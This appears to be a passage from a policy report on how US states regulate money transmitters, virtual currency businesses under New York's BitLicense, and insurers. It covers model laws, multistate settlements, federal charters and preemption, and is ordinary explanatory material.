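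A startup can avoid needing its own state licenses by working with a company that already has permission to operate, but not by moving to a lenient state. National banks generally don't need state licenses, and GAO found that some fintech companies had partnered with national or state banks to operate across the country without licenses of their own. In a typical arrangement, the bank holds the money and makes the transfer while the startup runs the app.

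The startup gives up some independence in return. Banks are liable for risks their partners create, so they take time to vet those partners, and fintech companies can face long delays. A bank that loses interest in the partnership can also leave the startup without a way to operate.

A licensed money transmitter can appoint another business as its authorized delegate, which is how a grocery store can sell money orders without its own license. The licensee must tell state regulators who its delegates are, but the reporting rules vary by state. Most states that use the model law accept a quarterly update, but Vermont requires 30 days' notice before a delegate's location changes and charges $25 for each new one.

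Other companies design their products to fall outside the law. Many states exempt an "agent of a payee", which collects money on behalf of a seller. The buyer's debt ends when the agent receives the payment, so the seller bears the loss if the agent fails before passing the money on. One mobile wallet provider told GAO that it was not subject to federal financial oversight because it only helped pass customer data through the card networks and did not transfer funds or authorize transactions. State and federal regulators told GAO that some wallet providers might also fall outside state money transmission rules.

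Regulatory arbitrage doesn't always weaken protection. If a company avoids licensing by partnering with a bank, the bank still has its own supervisor, and a licensed transmitter remains responsible for its delegates. But a wallet provider that falls outside both state and federal rules may have no financial regulator at all.

Another version did depend on choosing the right state, because only some states offer an industrial loan company charter, a limited bank charter that commercial companies can obtain and use to operate nationally. Two fintech lenders had applied for this charter by the time of GAO's report, though one withdrew.

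### Two attempts at a uniform law

States have tried twice to make their money transmission laws alike. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by state governments, published the Uniform Money Services Act in 2000. Vermont adopted it in 2001, but by 2020 only ten states and two territories had done so, and Scott notes that they interpreted it differently. The last three adopters, New Mexico and the two Carolinas, adopted it only in 2016.

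State financial regulators made the second attempt through their national body, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS). It circulated a draft in 2019 that borrowed from the earlier act. On September 9, 2021, it released the model law, the Money Transmission Modernization Act, to replace 50 separate sets of state rules (CSBS, 2021).

The model law spread much faster than the 2000 act. Thirty-one states had enacted it in full or in part by November 17, 2026 (CSBS, 2026). Louisiana joined that year, replacing a statute from 1966 (Jeansonne, 2026, *2026 Legislative Summary*). The count somewhat overstates the model law's advantage over the 2000 act because it includes states that adopted only a few provisions. Still, regulators and companies had written the model law together, so the officials who would apply it already supported it.

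CSBS often says that the model law covers 99 percent of money transmission. This statistic counts all the activity of any company that has a license in at least one adopting state. A company licensed in 49 states would have all its activity counted even if only one of them had adopted the model law. *CSBS President and CEO Brandon Milhorn Statement on the United States Department* already put the share of customer funds at 99.7 percent when only 22 states had adopted the law. The figure therefore provides almost no evidence of how similar the states' laws have become.

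Cooley found in August 2024 that adoption of the model law had widened some differences between states. The model law treats payroll companies as money transmitters because they take an employer's money and send it to workers. Six states adopted nearly all of the model law in 2024, but only Missouri kept that provision. Maine, another of the six, replaced the model law's surety bond formula with a fixed bond and extended its rules on receipts to business customers.

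States also keep amending the model law after they adopt it. CSBS's *2022-2026 Money Transmission Modernization Act Proposed and Enacted Legislation* (2026) shows that Nevada adopted the law in 2023 and exempted payroll companies two years later. Nebraska adopted it in 2025 and exempted some small payroll companies the following February. Michigan legislators have introduced two versions of the full model law, one covering payroll companies and one exempting them.

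States differ most on virtual currency. The working group behind the model law could not agree on how to regulate it and made that part optional, and only Maine, Minnesota and North Dakota had enacted it by August 2024. New York had created a separate license for virtual currency businesses in 2015. Hawaii long refused to let companies count the virtual currency they held against the virtual currency they owed, so a company that owed customers $10 million in bitcoin and held $10 million in bitcoin needed another $10 million in conventional assets. South Dakota's law requires companies to hold the same kind of virtual currency that they owe, so a company could obey both states only by setting aside assets twice.

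### The model law's net worth formula

The model law replaces the old fixed minimums with a formula that rises with a company's size. It uses tangible net worth, which leaves out assets such as goodwill that would be hard to sell in a crisis. The minimum is $100,000 or the result of the formula, whichever is greater. For a hypothetical company with $1.5 billion in total assets, the calculation is:

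| Portion of total assets | Rate | Net worth required |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 3% | $3 million |
| Next $900 million | 2% | $18 million |
| Remaining $500 million | 0.5% | $2.5 million |
| Total | | $23.5 million |

The large company needs $23.5 million in tangible net worth, or about 1.6 percent of its assets. A startup with $20 million in assets would need $600,000, or 3 percent. The formula therefore requires proportionally more of small companies. Once the large company has its $23.5 million, it can enter another state that uses the formula without raising more capital.

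That only works if every state measures net worth the same way. Suppose the company has $30 million in net worth on its books, including a $10 million asset that some examiners consider intangible. Under identically worded statutes, an examiner who counts the asset will find that the company has $6.5 million more than it needs, while one who excludes it will find a $3.5 million shortfall.

CSBS acknowledges "uneven adoption and interpretation" and has set up a process for companies and regulators to request common guidance. By April 2026, it had published guidance on how virtual currency, stablecoins and leases affect the calculation. The guidance may make examiners more consistent, but each state still decides how to apply its own law.

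### Shared licensing and examinations

States have also reduced duplication without making their laws identical. A company can file one application through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which CSBS operates, and meet most of each participating state's requirements. It must still file extra documents for some states, and each state makes its own licensing decision. CSBS staff and some fintech companies told GAO that the system had reduced paperwork only somewhat.

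In February 2018, seven states (Georgia, Illinois, Kansas, Massachusetts, Tennessee, Texas and Washington) agreed to standardize key parts of licensing and accept one another's findings. If one state has checked a company's business plan, for instance, the others don't need to check it again. This is close to reciprocity, but the company still needs a license from each state.

State regulators set up a task force in 2013 to coordinate examinations, and in 2017 it organized 64 of them. Examiners from several states work as a team, so a company can answer one set of questions instead of many. An association of state regulators said companies in the coordinated program might face two or three examinations a year, while those outside it might face up to 30. Those are the regulators' own figures, but they are some evidence that joint examinations can save more work than a few changes to statutory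 wording would.

### The Block settlement

States also cooperate on enforcement. On January 15, 2025, 48 state regulators settled with Block, the company behind Cash App, over failures in its controls against money laundering. More than 50 million people used the app. According to Digital Policy Alert's *State financial regulators reached settlement agreement with Block over alleged non-compliance*, Block agreed to pay a penalty of $79.075 million and $925,000 in administrative costs. The penalty averages about $1.65 million per state.

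The case grew out of a multistate examination. According to the CPIL blog, regulators found that from at least January 2021 to March 2023, Block had not properly checked its customers, monitored suspicious activity or filed required reports. Block settled without admitting or denying the findings. CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App* reports that seven states led the work, including California, Texas and Florida. Block had to hire an independent consultant, send the states a report within nine months, and correct any deficiencies within another 12 months.

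Forty-eight separate investigations would have been wasteful for everyone, and a small state would have struggled to investigate a company of Block's size alone. Each state still acted under its own authority. Block was licensed in every participating state, and the state money transmission regulators' *Settlement Agreement and Consent Order* treats each state as a separate party.

The settlement is good evidence that states can enforce together, but many of the duties Block neglected came from the federal Bank Secrecy Act. The regulators were therefore largely applying one national standard and did not have to reconcile 48 definitions of a violation. Block also cooperated, and the settlement still came nearly two years after the period under review ended. States might find it harder to act together against a company that fought the case or under laws that differed more.

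### The Comptroller's fintech charter

Payments companies have also sought a federal alternative to state licensing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks. In December 2016, it announced that it would consider special national bank charters for fintech companies, which could then operate nationwide without state licenses.

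CSBS sued the OCC in April 2017, and New York's financial regulator filed a separate case. A federal court dismissed New York's case that December because the OCC had not yet made a final decision that harmed the state. In 2021, a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of New York's renewed challenge on similar grounds, without deciding whether the charter was lawful. No final ruling went against the OCC, but companies could not be sure that a charter would survive.

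Some stakeholders told GAO that the charter would not suit small companies if it required as much capital as an ordinary bank charter. A startup might then avoid the fixed cost of obtaining 49 licenses but still have to cover that of becoming a bank.

The OCC's proposed federal charter probably sped up cooperation that states had already begun, though the dates alone can't prove it. The states' joint examination task force dates from 2013, and their licensing system is older. CSBS announced a wider effort to modernize fintech regulation in May 2017, five months after the OCC's proposal. The seven-state licensing agreement followed in February 2018, and the model law in 2021.

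### Stablecoins and the "substantially similar" test

In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which sets federal standards for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. But an issuer can choose state supervision if it has no more than $10 billion in stablecoins outstanding and its state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones.

Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, explains how the Treasury Department has proposed to apply that test. A state would have to match the federal rules on some subjects, including reserve assets and money laundering prevention. It could write its own rules on others, such as capital, if they protected customers at least as well as the federal rules do. An issuer that grew past $10 billion would generally move to federal supervision.

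Under the GENIUS Act, federal officials decide whether state rules are equivalent to federal ones, whereas the interoperability clauses in the frontier AI laws leave that decision to the states. The act is close to conditional preemption, since a state whose rules fall short can't supervise issuers under its own regime. It is less clear whether states face a deadline for seeking certification. In a May 2026 letter to the Senate Banking Committee, CSBS (2026) asked Congress to confirm that states could seek it at any time, partly because some legislatures don't meet every year.

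The $10 billion limit could create a new form of regulatory arbitrage. An issuer that preferred its state regulator might keep its stablecoins just below the limit or divide its business among several companies. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the proposal does not address this, and that states might compete for issuers by supervising them lightly.

CSBS objects more strongly to a provision that lets certain uninsured banks chartered in one state transmit money in another through a stablecoin subsidiary, and it wants Congress to repeal that provision. The second state would have less control over a company that held its residents' money. CSBS had more success with the Clarity Act, a broader bill on digital assets. The bill's drafters narrowed language that would have preempted much state regulation of money transmission.

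### The PACE Act

In April 2026, Representatives Young Kim and Sam Liccardo introduced a bill aimed at payments companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Payments Access and Consumer Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), or PACE Act, would create a federal registration with the OCC. Companies with at least 40 active state money transmitter licenses could apply, as could state-chartered banks and credit unions.

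A registered company that qualified through its 40 licenses could offer payment services in any state. It would have to hold reserves at least equal to what it owed customers, in safe assets such as cash, bank deposits and short-term Treasury securities. It could also ask for an account at a Federal Reserve bank, which would let it move money through the Fed's payment systems without a commercial bank. If the OCC did not decide on a complete application within 180 days, approval would be automatic.

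The bill would help established companies much more than new ones. A company with 40 licenses would avoid the expense of getting licensed in the last nine states and gain access to the Federal Reserve. A startup with no licenses would still have to obtain 40 or find another way to qualify, such as a state bank charter. If licenses cost $100,000 each, a startup would spend $4 million before it could register and save only $900,000 on the remaining nine.

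The 40-license rule lets federal officials rely on checks that many states have already made, and the bill leaves state regulators with responsibilities. They could, for instance, run the insolvency proceedings if a registered company failed. But the bill barely addresses which of a state's rules would apply to a registered company with no license there. States would probably contest that point if Congress passed the bill.

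CSBS had already answered the broader case for federal oversight. Responding to Treasury Department remarks at a payments symposium in Chicago, Milhorn argued that the lack of a federal regulator "does not, in and of itself, constitute a regulatory gap", since states already license companies, examine them and protect customer funds. The Block settlement supports him on that point. But payments companies mostly complain that too many regulators do the same job, and showing that states supervise well doesn't address that complaint.

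## New York's BitLicense

In June 2015, New York created a license specifically for virtual currency businesses, known as the BitLicense. Other states at the time either applied their money transmission laws to these businesses or left them alone. The Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which will also house the office that administers the RAISE Act, wrote the rule without a vote in the legislature.

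NYDFS acted after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost an estimated $560 million of its customers' bitcoins. It also hoped to make New York a global center for the bitcoin industry, according to Reuters' *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016). Approval from a tough regulator might win over customers who didn't yet trust the industry. NYDFS was counting on a race to the top, but the first visible result was that many companies stopped serving New Yorkers.

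### What the rule added to ordinary licensing

The NYDFS rule, *Virtual Currencies*, covers companies that store, exchange, transmit or issue virtual currency as a business involving New York or its residents. Writing software or accepting bitcoin in a shop does not by itself require a license.

Like a money transmitter license, the rule requires a bond or trust account, regular examinations and controls against money laundering. The main addition is that a licensee needs written approval from NYDFS before it offers New Yorkers a materially new product or materially changes an existing one. None of the four typical requirements for money transmitters gives a regulator that power.

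NYDFS also sets each licensee's minimum capital individually, based on factors such as its assets, debts and trading volume. A company therefore can't calculate its requirement in advance, which the formula in the money transmission model law would let it do. Licensees must hold the same type and amount of virtual currency that they owe customers, and may not lend or pledge it. They also can't work through unlicensed agents, so a grocery store couldn't sell bitcoin for a licensee the way it sells money orders.

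Every employee with access to customer funds must also provide fingerprints. A licensee must notify NYDFS within 24 hours if one person trades more than $10,000 of one virtual currency for another in a day, unless federal law already requires a report. Examiners may look at a company's activities outside New York if they think those activities could affect its licensed business.

The BitLicense does not replace the state's money transmitter license. The New York subsidiary of Galaxy, a trading firm, obtained both on May 15, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Galaxy approved for a BitLicense*.

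### What an application cost

NYDFS charged a $5,000 filing fee, which it kept even if it denied the application. Legal work cost much more. Jaron Lukasiewicz, chief executive of the exchange Coinsetter, said his company spent nearly $50,000 (Roberts, 2015, *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York*). George Frost, chief legal officer of another exchange, Bitstamp, put his company's cost at about $100,000.

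Other accounts give a figure of around $100,000, but they are not all independent. Bitcoin Magazine's *While Other Companies Leave NY, Coinbase Submits BitLicense Application* attributes it to Frost, and WAMC, an Albany radio station, attributes it to companies that were leaving. Five years later, the law firm Carlton Fields put legal fees alone at upwards of $100,000 in *New York's Relaxed BitLicense Could Still Take Lessons From Wyoming's Permissive Approach*.

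Lawyers told Reuters that a completed BitLicense application could run to 500 pages, including compliance manuals, while WAMC reported some 5,000. The lawyers' figure is more plausible, since they prepared such applications and the departing companies had a grievance.

The founder of BitQuick, a small exchange, told SiliconANGLE (2015) that even the $5,000 fee would stop many of the youngest startups from trying. The cost estimates exclude keeping a license, which became more expensive after a 2022 state law let NYDFS charge licensees for supervising them (Crowell & Moring, *New Law Gives NYDFS Authority to Make Virtual Currency Business Activities*, 2022).

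### Who left and who stayed

Companies already operating in New York had until August 8, 2015, to apply for a BitLicense. Roberts (2015), in *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*, reported that ShapeShift, which let people swap virtual currencies without opening an account, stopped serving New York in June, about a week after NYDFS released the rule. By mid-August, Kraken, Bitfinex, Poloniex, LocalBitcoins, Paxful, BitQuick, GoCoin and three others had also stopped. Coinbase, Circle, itBit and Coinsetter stayed. Roberts counted 22 applicants by then.

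Funding explains part of why some companies stayed in New York and others left, since most of the best-funded ones stayed. But Bitfinex left, and Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex, Kraken Latest to Pull out of NY as BitLicense Grace* describes it as the world's largest exchange by dollar volume. Coinsetter seriously considered not applying for a license, but Lukasiewicz wanted to avoid the legal risk and thought having one might reassure customers.

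A better explanation is how much a company expected to earn in New York. Kraken didn't offer dollar trading to Americans, which limited what it could earn from New York customers. Its chief executive, Jesse Powell, said in CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex Cut Services in New York* that the state's entire exchange market did not justify the cost of compliance, and that growing competition in the United States had influenced the decision to cut services there. If an application costs $100,000 and an exchange earns $20 a year from each customer, it needs 5,000 New York customers to recover that cost in a year.

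ShapeShift could not have complied with the BitLicense without changing its product, even with more money. The rule requires licensees to verify their customers' identities, and ShapeShift's appeal was that customers didn't have to sign up. Its chief executive, Erik Voorhees, told Reuters that collecting personal information would create a target for hackers.

Companies already operating in New York also had an advantage over newcomers, which had to wait for approval before they could start. Most existing companies could keep operating while they waited for a decision, so Coinbase could serve New Yorkers for well over a year before it received its license in January 2017.

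### Blocking customers and moving offices

Most of the companies in what news reports called an exodus only stopped serving New Yorkers. Bitfinex was based in Hong Kong and Kraken in San Francisco, so neither had a New York headquarters to move. In *BitLicense Restrictions for New York Customers*, Bitfinex only withdrew services from the state's residents. Roberts mentions moving trucks for some companies headquartered in the state but doesn't name them.

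As with an ordinary money transmitter license, a company could not avoid the BitLicense by moving its office out of New York if it kept its customers there. A company in Manhattan that served only foreigners would probably need one too, because the rule also covers business that takes place in the state.

If a company blocks a state's residents, the residents lose a service, but the state loses few jobs. If the company moves its offices out of the state but keeps its customers there, the state loses jobs and taxes, but residents notice little. Moving offices doesn't exempt a company from a rule based on where customers live, so the main risk of a strict rule of this kind is that residents will have fewer services to choose from.

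A website can easily block users in New York, but pulling out is harder for a business with physical equipment there. Unbank, which ran bitcoin machines, had to shut down its first one in Albany.

Powell later suggested that New Yorkers avoid the restrictions by setting up a shell company in Wyoming for $100 (Wieczner, 2018, *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck*). That probably wouldn't have worked legally, since the rule counts anyone located in or doing business in New York as a resident.

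### Eleven years of licensing

NYDFS granted licenses slowly. It had issued two by October 2016, five by May 2018 and ten by November 2018. Carlton Fields counted 25 by June 2020, but CoinDesk's list of 25 approved entities includes six trust companies, which suggests that only 19 held BitLicenses.

The rule requires NYDFS to decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application. But NYDFS determines when an application is complete, and can extend the deadline. Genesis Global Trading applied in August 2015 and waited until May 2018 for a decision. BitPay, a payments company, expected approval in early 2018, but the financial quarter ended before NYDFS decided, and BitPay had to resubmit its paperwork. Japan began licensing exchanges in April 2017 and had approved 16 by the start of 2018.

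Staffing was part of the problem. Benjamin Lawsky, who led NYDFS while it wrote the rule, left just after it took effect, and some of the senior staff who understood it soon followed. The general counsel of Coinsource, which runs bitcoin machines, told Wieczner that no single requirement was unreasonable but that the process could not take three years. His complaint suggests that a better-staffed agency could have made the same rule much less burdensome.

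New applications also slowed. Hackett, Roberts and Wieczner (2018, *The Ledger*) learned through a public records request that NYDFS received 26 applications in the first year but only ten more by November 2018, even though the industry had grown enormously.

In June 2020, NYDFS published guidance on adding new currencies and proposed a framework for conditional licenses. The law firm Steptoe called these the most significant changes since 2015. The original rule already allowed conditional licenses, but under the new framework a company could enter the market by working with an existing licensee, as PayPal did with Paxos.

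NYDFS still issues BitLicenses. The law firm A&O Shearman, in Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026), lists licenses for MoonPay and Bullish in 2025 and for Strike and Galaxy in 2026. The trading firm B2C2 gained its New York authorization by December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York License Expands B2C2's Institutional Crypto Trading*. Circle, the first licensee, also obtained a New York trust charter for a subsidiary in July 2026, according to Orrick's *NYDFS grants limited purpose trust charter to fintech subsidiary* (2026).

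The companies that left in 2015 have been slower to return. None appears among the dated entries on CoinDesk's list, which run to July 2019, or among the recent licensees that A&O Shearman names. Kraken's parent has pursued other charters. Its Wyoming bank gained direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment system in March 2026, and by May the parent had applied for a national trust charter, according to *Kraken Parent Payward Applies for US Federal Licence To Support Growth* (2026).

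New York has become tougher on companies that serve its residents without a license. In early 2026, NYDFS ordered three platforms to stop and imposed penalties of $100,000 to $500,000. The Manhattan district attorney and a state senator have proposed making unlicensed operation a crime.

### Other states and Congress

Other states were slow to copy New York. By October 2016, Washington had licensed seven virtual currency companies under its ordinary money transmission law, and California legislators had recently withdrawn their second proposal to regulate the industry. Louisiana passed a licensing law for virtual currency businesses in 2020, five years after New York's rule, and California passed its Digital Financial Assets Law in 2023. Wyoming became known for a more permissive approach.

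*Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, offers some evidence on why states regulate. It counts how many of 15 kinds of crypto law each state had in force every month from 2010 to 2022. States tended to have more of these laws after more consumer complaints about virtual currency and after more industry lobbying. The link with lobbying was much stronger in states with large financial sectors. The paper suggests that entrepreneurs and investors wanted rules that would make the industry look legitimate and help investors identify good companies.

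That finding suggests that industry doesn't always resist state rules. But the index counts a tax exemption or a program for testing products under relaxed rules the same as a strict license, so industry may have lobbied mainly for the friendlier laws. The study also relies on federal lobbying records, because states don't disclose lobbying consistently. Its results help explain why states pass crypto laws, but not why so few copied the BitLicense.

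Congress has not overridden the BitLicense. The GENIUS Act displaces some state licensing for stablecoin issuers, and a national trust charter can displace ordinary money transmitter licensing. Bloomberg Government's *Digital Asset Companies Struggle Under Patchwork State Licensing* (2026), written by lawyers, says it is unsettled whether the act or a charter would free a company from the BitLicense.

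### Lost innovation or better screening

Coin Center's *Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense's threat to innovation* sets out the industry's main objection. The advocacy group accepted that well-funded companies could comply, but worried that people with new ideas and little money would look at the requirements and never start. The drop in applications after the first year fits that account, but it could also mean that the rule mostly deterred companies that could not have protected their customers' money.

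Licensing delays left New Yorkers with fewer trading platforms to choose from. Robinhood offered virtual currency trading in 15 states by May 2018 but did not receive its New York license until January 2019.

Defenders of the rule say it kept out weak companies. NYDFS had denied five of 36 applications by November 2018, though that doesn't show whether those companies would have harmed anyone. FTX, the exchange that collapsed in November 2022, never held a New York license, which is striking but only one example.

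Licensed companies have had serious failings too. Block paid New York $40 million in April 2025 over weak controls on Cash App. In August, Paxos agreed to a $48.5 million settlement, including $22 million to improve its compliance. Aganga-Williams (2026), in *Financial Crime 2026*, points out that NYDFS uses the BitLicense for continuing supervision as well as for screening applicants. On that view, the penalties show that the system is working, even though approval did not guarantee good conduct.

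Aquilina and colleagues provide the best quantitative test because they compare New York with other states. They followed 152 crypto companies for about two years before and after the rule, matching those headquartered in New York to similar ones elsewhere. The New York companies raised about 26 percent more venture capital than their matches, or roughly $1.1 million more each, when they should have raised less if the BitLicense had scared off investors.

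With controls for company characteristics such as age, that average increase was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Even with the controls, though, funding for young New York companies rose significantly more than funding for older ones. Among young companies, those still operating in October 2023 had raised about three times as much as those that went bankrupt. The paper argues that the rule made companies disclose more, which helped investors pick better ones.

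Because only one state adopted the rule, some other change in New York in 2015 could have produced the same pattern. The authors tried to rule this out by comparing New York's crypto companies with its other fintech companies and by checking that the pattern did not appear in California. A harder problem is that they classified companies by headquarters, while the rule also covers companies elsewhere that serve New Yorkers. Kraken would count as unaffected, although it gave up its New York customers because of the rule, while a New York software company that never needed a license would count as affected.

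The study is therefore decent evidence that the BitLicense did not drive investors away from New York's own crypto companies. It can't show whether New Yorkers were better off, because it doesn't measure the services they lost or the frauds and failures they avoided. Answering that would require comparing customers' choices and losses in New York with those in similar states, before and after 2015.

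## State insurance regulation

Unlike the BitLicense, insurance regulation exists in every state, and state officials have coordinated their rules since 1871, when they formed what is now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC is a voluntary body of the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, and it can't give its members orders. The industry state regulators oversee collected about $1.6 trillion in premiums in 2008, according to GAO's *Insurance Reciprocity And Uniformity* (2009). Congress has threatened several times to step in, sometimes with a deadline, so insurance is a better test than money transmission of whether federal pressure makes states align their laws.

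### How insurance stayed with the states

In the 1860s, Virginia made out-of-state insurers deposit bonds with the state before their agents could be licensed. Samuel Paul sold policies for New York insurers without a license, and Virginia convicted him. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because issuing an insurance policy was not "a transaction of commerce". The commerce clause therefore gave Paul no protection, and by the same reasoning it seemed to give Congress no power over insurers. States regulated the industry alone for the next 75 years.

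That ended when the federal government prosecuted a group of fire insurers for fixing premiums in six states. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that insurance sold across state lines is interstate commerce and that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, applies to it. *Regulation of Insurance Under the McCarran Act*, a 1950 article by Donovan, a lawyer for an insurers' rating bureau, describes the alarm over the case. Thirty-five states had filed briefs supporting the insurers, and 41 asked the Court to rehear the case.

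The states feared losing their insurance taxes and licensing laws. Insurers had a more immediate problem, because in most lines of insurance they pooled data on past losses and agreed on prices. Without state supervision, doing so could now be a federal crime.

Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which President Roosevelt signed on March 9, 1945. NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024) says that NAIC proposed the bill. The act declares that state regulation and taxation of insurance are in the public interest, and that silence from Congress does not prevent states from regulating or taxing it.

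This declaration removed most of the limits that the dormant commerce clause places on state insurance law. South Carolina taxed out-of-state insurers 3 percent of their premiums and exempted its own insurers from the tax. Courts would normally strike down such favoritism, but in 1946 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the tax because Congress had consented to it.

### Reverse preemption

Under the act, a state insurance law also overrides a conflicting general federal law, the opposite of the usual rule. Lawyers call this reverse preemption. The act's central sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* chapter, provides that no act of Congress shall "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, unless the act "specifically relates to the business of insurance".

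In *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Supreme Court considered two conflicting rules for paying a failed insurer's creditors. A general federal statute on insolvent debtors put the US government first, while Ohio's law on failed insurers put policyholders ahead of the government. The Court held that Ohio's order of payment prevailed to the extent that it protected policyholders, because the federal statute did not specifically concern insurance.

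Despite reverse preemption, a general federal law still applies to insurers if it does not impair state regulation. In *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), the Court let policyholders sue a health insurer under a federal racketeering law because the suit did not interfere with Nevada's insurance rules. Congress can also override any state insurance law with a statute that specifically addresses insurance.

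### Was the 1945 act a temporary moratorium?

Some writers say Congress meant the arrangement to be temporary. Hennosy (2025), a former NAIC staff member, writes in the column *Regulating the Robots* that people called the McCarran-Ferguson Act "The Moratorium Bill" before it passed, and that its moratorium was supposed to end after 1948.

The claim is right about the moratorium but wrong if it means that state authority had an expiry date. The end date applied only to the suspension of the antitrust laws, not to the sentences on state authority and reverse preemption. The suspension originally ran until January 1, 1948, and was extended to June 30 of that year. Roosevelt's signing statement, which Donovan reproduces, describes a moratorium "from the application of the antitrust laws" to give states time to adjust their own laws. Hennosy's other column, *The current interpretation of the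 McCarran-Ferguson Act is only a specter*, quotes a 1948 article under Senator McCarran's name that uses "moratorium" in the same sense.

Since 1948, the antitrust laws have applied to insurance only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State law", so the exemption did not simply lapse that year either. Insurers could keep setting prices jointly if states supervised them, but boycotts, coercion and intimidation were never exempt. Hennosy's description of state authority as contingent, which the NAIC also uses, is better supported. Congress can withdraw that authority at any time, and in a law signed in January 2021 it removed most of the antitrust exemption for health insurers.

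The word "moratorium" can mislead anyone comparing 1945 with recent AI proposals, because the 1945 moratorium held back federal law so that states could legislate, while an AI moratorium would hold back state law.

### How the NAIC makes state rules alike

The NAIC's basic tool is the model law. State legislatures have often ignored models they saw no need for, so the association ties its most important ones to accreditation. Since 1990 it has reviewed whether each state insurance department has the legal powers, staff and procedures to supervise insurers' finances. A department can't be accredited unless its state has enacted certain model laws or close equivalents.

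Accreditation matters because state regulators rely on one another's work. When an insurer operates in 40 states, its home state's regulator examines its finances, and the other 39 regulators would rather not repeat the work. If the home state lacks accreditation, they have less reason to accept its examination. The insurer then faces duplicate examinations, which gives it a motive to lobby the home state's legislature to pass the laws needed for accreditation. All 50 states are now accredited.

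Accreditation requires states to have, among other laws, one on risk-based capital, the minimum an insurer must hold given the risks it takes. The NAIC adopted a formula for this minimum in the early 1990s to supplement fixed minimums that took little account of an insurer's size or investments. The formula assigns a dollar amount to each type of risk and combines most of these amounts by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, on the assumption that the losses won't all happen at once.

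Suppose a simplified insurer has $30 million of investment risk and $40 million of risk from claims. The combined figure is $50 million (√(30² + 40²)), rather than $70 million. Half of that, $25 million, is the "authorized control level", against which regulators compare the insurer's actual capital:

| Capital as a share of the control level | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| 200% or more | None |
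| 150% to 200% | The insurer must submit a plan to improve |
| 100% to 150% | The regulator examines the insurer and can order corrections |
| 70% to 100% | The regulator may take control |
| Below 70% | The regulator must take control |

An insurer with $45 million in capital would be at 180 percent and have to submit a plan. Fixed triggers make it harder for a state to be lenient with a local employer. Some insurers have still engaged in regulatory arbitrage by moving liabilities to captive reinsurers, which belong to the insurer's own group and often follow lighter rules.

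States also run guaranty funds, which pay the policyholders of a failed insurer up to a limit, commonly $300,000. Each fund generally covers its own state's residents and is financed mostly by charges on the surviving insurers there. If an insurer fails with $200 million in covered claims and only 5 percent of them are in its home state, other states' funds pay about $190 million. Those states therefore have a direct interest in how well the home state regulates the insurer, and accreditation gives them some influence over that.

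For product approval, states went further and created a shared commission through the interstate product compact. Insurers usually need a state's permission to sell a new policy, but the commission approves life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care policies once for all member states. The commission dates from 2006, and by March 2009 the compact had 34 members. California, Florida and New York had stayed out, and industry participants told GAO that nonmembers thought their own consumer protections were better. Consumer groups objected that the commission kept filings secret until it approved them.

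The compact does not cover property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies. State regulators told GAO that a life insurance policy can move with its owner, but a home policy depends on local storms and earthquakes. Liability policies must also fit each state's rules on damages. Some variation in insurance law thus reflects real local differences, and a single national rule would have to reproduce it.

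### What separate filings cost

The evidence on the burden of filing in each state is mostly descriptive. Insurers told GAO that preparing different applications for different states took time and money and delayed new products. They also complained of "desk drawer" practices, the unwritten habits of individual reviewers. GAO reported that these inefficiencies might raise prices, but it did not estimate by how much.

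A shared electronic system, launched by the NAIC in 1998, has removed some of the filing work. Filings through it grew from about 7,000 in 2001 to about 550,000 in 2008. The NAIC and some regulators and industry groups said errors had fallen sharply. But the system only standardizes how an insurer submits a product, and each state still reviews the product in its own way.

If each of the 550,000 filings had cost an insurer $5,000, the total would have been $2.75 billion, or about 0.17 percent of premiums that year. The $5,000 is an invented figure. A national regulator would also require filings, so only part of that total would be due to state-by-state regulation. Delay could easily cost more than the filings themselves. An insurer that waits a year for approval in a large state loses a year of sales there, and customers go without the product.

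### Insolvencies and accreditation

Congress began to question state supervision when more insurers failed. The Cato Institute's *Should Feds Regulate Insurance Company Solvency* reports that in the 1970s an average of six property and liability insurers a year failed and needed guaranty fund money. In 1989, 23 insurers failed, and 14 of those failures had led to charges on other insurers by the end of the year.

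Representative John Dingell began holding hearings in 1988, and his subcommittee published a report, *Failed Promises*, in 1990. The report blamed several large insurer failures of the mid-1980s on bad management, fraud and ineffective state regulation, according to the Cato Institute's *Policyholder Runs, Life Insurance Company Failures, and Insurance Solvency Regulation*. Executive Life, a life insurer that had invested heavily in junk bonds, collapsed in 1991 while the hearings were still going on.

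Two bills made the threat of federal regulation concrete. Senator Howard Metzenbaum's 1991 bill would have set up a federal commission to certify state insurance departments and barred uncertified states from licensing insurers that operated across state lines. Dingell's 1992 bill would have let insurers choose a federal license. Neither bill became law.

The NAIC built its accreditation program to head off federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pressure Mounts to Curb Insurance Industry Guard*. States responded quickly. The paper's *Insurance Regulation Is About to Get Tougher* reported that by 1993 nearly every state had passed some of the NAIC's model laws, including states that had not yet applied for accreditation.

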